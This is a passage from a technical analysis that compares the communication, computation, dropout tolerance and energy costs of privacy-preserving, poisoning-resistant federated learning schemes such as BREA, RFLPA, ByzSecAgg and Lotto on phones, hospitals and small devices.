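Mai and colleagues measured about 82.5 MB of traffic per participant in each round of RFLPA, almost regardless of the number of participants. BREA needed 1,910 MB with 300 participants and 3,814 MB with 600. Mai and colleagues summarize RFLPA's saving over BREA as more than 75%, and it reached 99.3% with 2,000 participants. With only 40 participants, BREA would need about 260 MB, counted the same way, so RFLPA would save about two thirds.

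These figures probably understate the traffic of both schemes. BREA's 1,910 MB equals 301 model lengths, just enough for 299 shares, one share of the sum and one download of the model. The figure therefore excludes commitments, and it implies four-byte numbers. With 32-byte numbers, RFLPA's traffic would be closer to 660 MB, which would take two minutes to transfer at 44 megabits per second.

Computation is the larger problem. One round took this many minutes:

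| Participants | BREA, each participant | RFLPA, each participant | BREA, server | RFLPA, server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 44.7 | 3.4 | 75.9 | 6.7 |
| 200 | 101.4 | 11.4 | 145.3 | 8.5 |
| 300 | 182.3 | 24.5 | 217.0 | 15.0 |
| 400 | 294.3 | 42.6 | 287.2 | 26.5 |

RFLPA's traffic stays about the same as the group grows, but the time per participant increases more than twelvefold between 100 and 400 participants, as expected from the N² term in re-sharing. RFLPA therefore suits rounds of 100 participants much better than rounds of 400.

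RFLPA takes less time than BREA mostly because its shares are shorter, and partly because its selection rule is simpler. To separate the two effects, Mai and colleagues also ran RFLPA with Krum. With 300 participants, each participant needed 182 minutes under BREA, 46 under RFLPA with Krum, and 25 under RFLPA with its own rule.

All these times come from a 16-core server with 64 GB of memory, running Python. A phone is slower, although a compiled program might make up for much of that. Phones also take part infrequently. Each client in the accuracy tests joined two of the 200 rounds on average, which at 3.4 minutes per round would add about seven minutes of computation over the whole training run. The operator would notice the delay more, because 200 rounds with 3.4 minutes for the participants and 6.7 for the server add up to 34 hours.

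### Dropouts and repeated exchanges

In ordinary federated averaging, a phone can leave once it has uploaded its update, but in the private schemes it has to stay, or the other phones have to make up for its absence. BREA takes three rounds of messages and RFLPA takes four, and each round lasts until the slowest phone the server waits for has responded.

BREA's main settings allow for only one dropout among 40 participants. If each phone has a 2% chance of dropping out before it reports its distances, two or more will drop out in about 19% of rounds. In those rounds, the attackers can send false reports to stop the server from recovering the distances.

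RFLPA has a larger margin for dropouts and false results in its test with 100 participants. If 5% of the remaining phones leave during each of the first two rounds of messages, about 90 can still supply results for re-sharing. That is nine more than the protocol needs, so it can correct up to four false results. SecAgg tolerates the most dropouts, partly because it doesn't have to correct false distances.

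### No direct links between phones

BREA and ByzSecAgg both assume a direct link between every pair of participants. Mai and colleagues call this unrealistic for mobile devices, which struggle to connect to each other and verify each other's identities.

BREA could send its shares through the server, as RFLPA does, but the server's traffic would rise sharply. With 40 participants, the server would relay 40 × 39 shares of 6.4 MB, or 10 GB in each direction per round. With 1,000 participants, the total would be 6.4 TB. ByzSecAgg would reduce this to 64 GB with K = 200, but only to 581 GB with K = 22, which is a strong reason to make K as large as possible when the server relays the shares.

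Both schemes also need a broadcast channel for commitments, so that every participant receives the same ones. A dishonest server relaying them could send different commitments to different participants. To detect this, participants would have to compare signed fingerprints of what they received, which would add little data but require one more exchange.

### What Lotto adds

Lotto, which protects the choice of participants, is cheap by comparison. Jiang and colleagues ran it with SecAgg on cloud machines with four virtual processors and 8 GB of memory, and limited each connection to 44 megabits per second to imitate a phone. These are the results for one round with 700 clients, 70 of whom took part:

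| Task | Round without Lotto | Round with Lotto | Participant's time without Lotto | Participant's time with Lotto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten characters | 3.5 min | 3.8 min | 2.0 min | 2.8 min |
| Photos | 5.7 min | 6.2 min | 4.1 min | 5.1 min |
| Next-word prediction | 40.1 min | 39.6 min | 24.8 min | 33.9 min |

Jiang and colleagues report that Lotto increased round time by less than 10%, although the unrounded times for the two image tasks show an increase slightly above 10%. Participants were busy for up to 40% longer, but this hardly delayed the round because they worked in parallel with the server. Traffic rose by less than 1%. In the word-prediction task, the server handled 6.56 GB per round, including 1.3 MB for Lotto.

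The same tests show that SecAgg itself takes time. In word prediction without Lotto, a participant's time rose from 6.7 minutes with 10 participants to 24.8 minutes with 70. Each participant should have done about the same amount of training, so most of the increase probably came from secure aggregation and waiting for others. SecAgg+ would reduce the increase.

### Measurements on small devices

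Many published speeds are of little use for judging how fast these defences would run on phones or sensors. For example, Kasyap and colleagues reported times of under a second for their encrypted system, but they used a machine with 112 logical processors and 256 GB of memory.

More telling measurements come from the Raspberry Pi 4, a single-board computer about the size of a credit card. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Framework with Post-Quantum Secure Aggregation* (2026) used one with 4 GB of memory to stand in for an industrial device that helps detect cyberattacks. One round took 31.1 seconds:

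- 23.4 seconds for training
- 4.8 seconds for secure aggregation, with keys meant to withstand quantum computers
- 1.6 seconds for differential privacy
- the remaining 1.3 seconds for other work, including sending the data

Secure aggregation increased each participant's traffic by 9.5 KB, or 3.7%. The paper describes this as practical for updates every one to five minutes. At one-minute intervals, however, the device would spend half its time on federated learning.

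The low overhead also depends on using masks. *One-Shot Secure Aggregation* (2025) combines masks with encryption and tested this method on the same kind of computer. With 50 clients and updates of 8,192 numbers, each client needed 0.43 seconds and uploaded 787 KB, about 12 times as much data as without protection. If time and upload size grow in proportion to the length of the update, each client would need 84 seconds and upload 154 MB for the classifier with 1.6 million parameters.

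Masks alone are faster. *SecFD-FL* (2026) trains a model with 46,860 parameters to forecast the power needed to charge electric cars. With five clients, generating the masks for one update took 10.4 milliseconds on a standard processor. Scaling this up to 40 participants and 1.6 million parameters gives about 3.5 seconds. The clients exchange keys only once, before training, which SecAgg can't do because of how it handles dropouts.

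None of these tests ran a private comparison such as BREA's or RFLPA's on the device. The estimates above suggest that a Raspberry Pi could run one if the model were small. With the car-charging model, BREA's shares for 40 participants would total 7.5 MB, which is manageable over wi-fi. But a low-power radio link of 100 kilobits per second would take ten minutes to send them, compared with 15 seconds for the plain update.

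A microcontroller, the kind of chip inside a simple sensor, often has less than a megabyte of working memory. With 40 participants, it would have to store 1.3 MB of shares under BREA, even for a model with only 8,192 parameters. Under SecAgg, it would need to store only the update and one mask, about 66 KB, because it can generate the masks one after another.

Battery capacity is another limit. If a Raspberry Pi draws about 5 watts, the 31.1-second round uses 156 joules, including 24 for secure aggregation. A phone battery holds around 54,000 joules, so a round like this would use 0.3% of a charge. A coin cell holds about 2,500 joules and would be empty after 16 rounds, mostly because of the training. Phones usually train only while charging and on unmetered wi-fi, which removes most of the concern about energy and data charges, but also means that a phone leaves the round when its owner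 unplugs it.

### Shorter updates and fewer partners

The resources needed for private comparison depend mainly on the length of an update and the number of partners, so reducing either one helps. In the digit test by Egger and Bitar, participants shared 64 slopes instead of a full gradient. With updates that short, BREA's shares for 40 participants would total 10 KB. The reduction may be smaller over a whole training run, because such updates carry less information and training can take many more rounds, such as the 20,000 their language model needed.

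*Privacy-Preserving Federated Averaging with Byzantine Aggregators in Asynchronous Networks* (2026) has each client communicate with a small group of aggregators instead of with the other clients. The client sends its masked update once and shares only a short secret used to generate the mask, so its workload doesn't grow when more clients join. The design protects the averaging against misbehaving aggregators, but a client can still submit a poisoned update.

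### Hospitals, phones and sensors

Hospitals are the best match for BREA. They are few, have fast wired connections, and can keep a server running throughout a round. With ten hospitals, each would send ten model lengths, or 512 MB with 32-byte numbers, which takes four seconds at one gigabit per second. The same transfer for a language model with a billion parameters would take 43 minutes per round, so even hospitals could use BREA only for fairly small models. Ten participants are enough to tolerate one attacker, three colluders and one dropout while keeping five updates. BREA's commitments leak information, and this would need to be fixed before hospitals used it.

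Secure aggregation without a filter has less overhead for hospitals, but Rajabi and Toorani found that the overhead of basic SecAgg rose substantially as the number of simulated hospitals grew from 10 to 70. They also found that letting participants verify the result added more traffic and computation. Encryption can add much more overhead. It increased computation by 30% to 1,200% in the simulated hospitals described by Zorz (2026) in *Privacy-preserving AI can protect your heart data, the bill is the problem*.

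ByzSecAgg is best suited to hundreds of reliable machines with few attackers, such as servers at the branches of a large bank. With fewer machines, K stays small, and dropouts among phones reduce it further. In the example with 1,000 participants, increasing dropouts from 200 to 500 would cut the largest possible K from 200 to 50 and raise each participant's traffic from 70 to 262 MB.

Phones can run SecAgg or SecAgg+ with Lotto, but this leaves poisoned updates in the sum. Of the three filtering schemes, RFLPA is the least demanding for phones, provided that rounds stay near 100 participants and the operator has representative clean data. It uses too much data for most mobile plans but is practical over home wi-fi. Limiting the length of updates uses less data than comparing them, and it may be enough where attackers are rare.

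Battery-powered sensors can handle masks and small models at most. If a filter is necessary, a gateway such as a Raspberry Pi can collect readings from all the sensors on a site and take part in the training on their behalf. The gateway then has access to the raw data, which is acceptable if the gateway and sensors have the same owner. However, anyone who controls the gateway can falsify the whole site's data.
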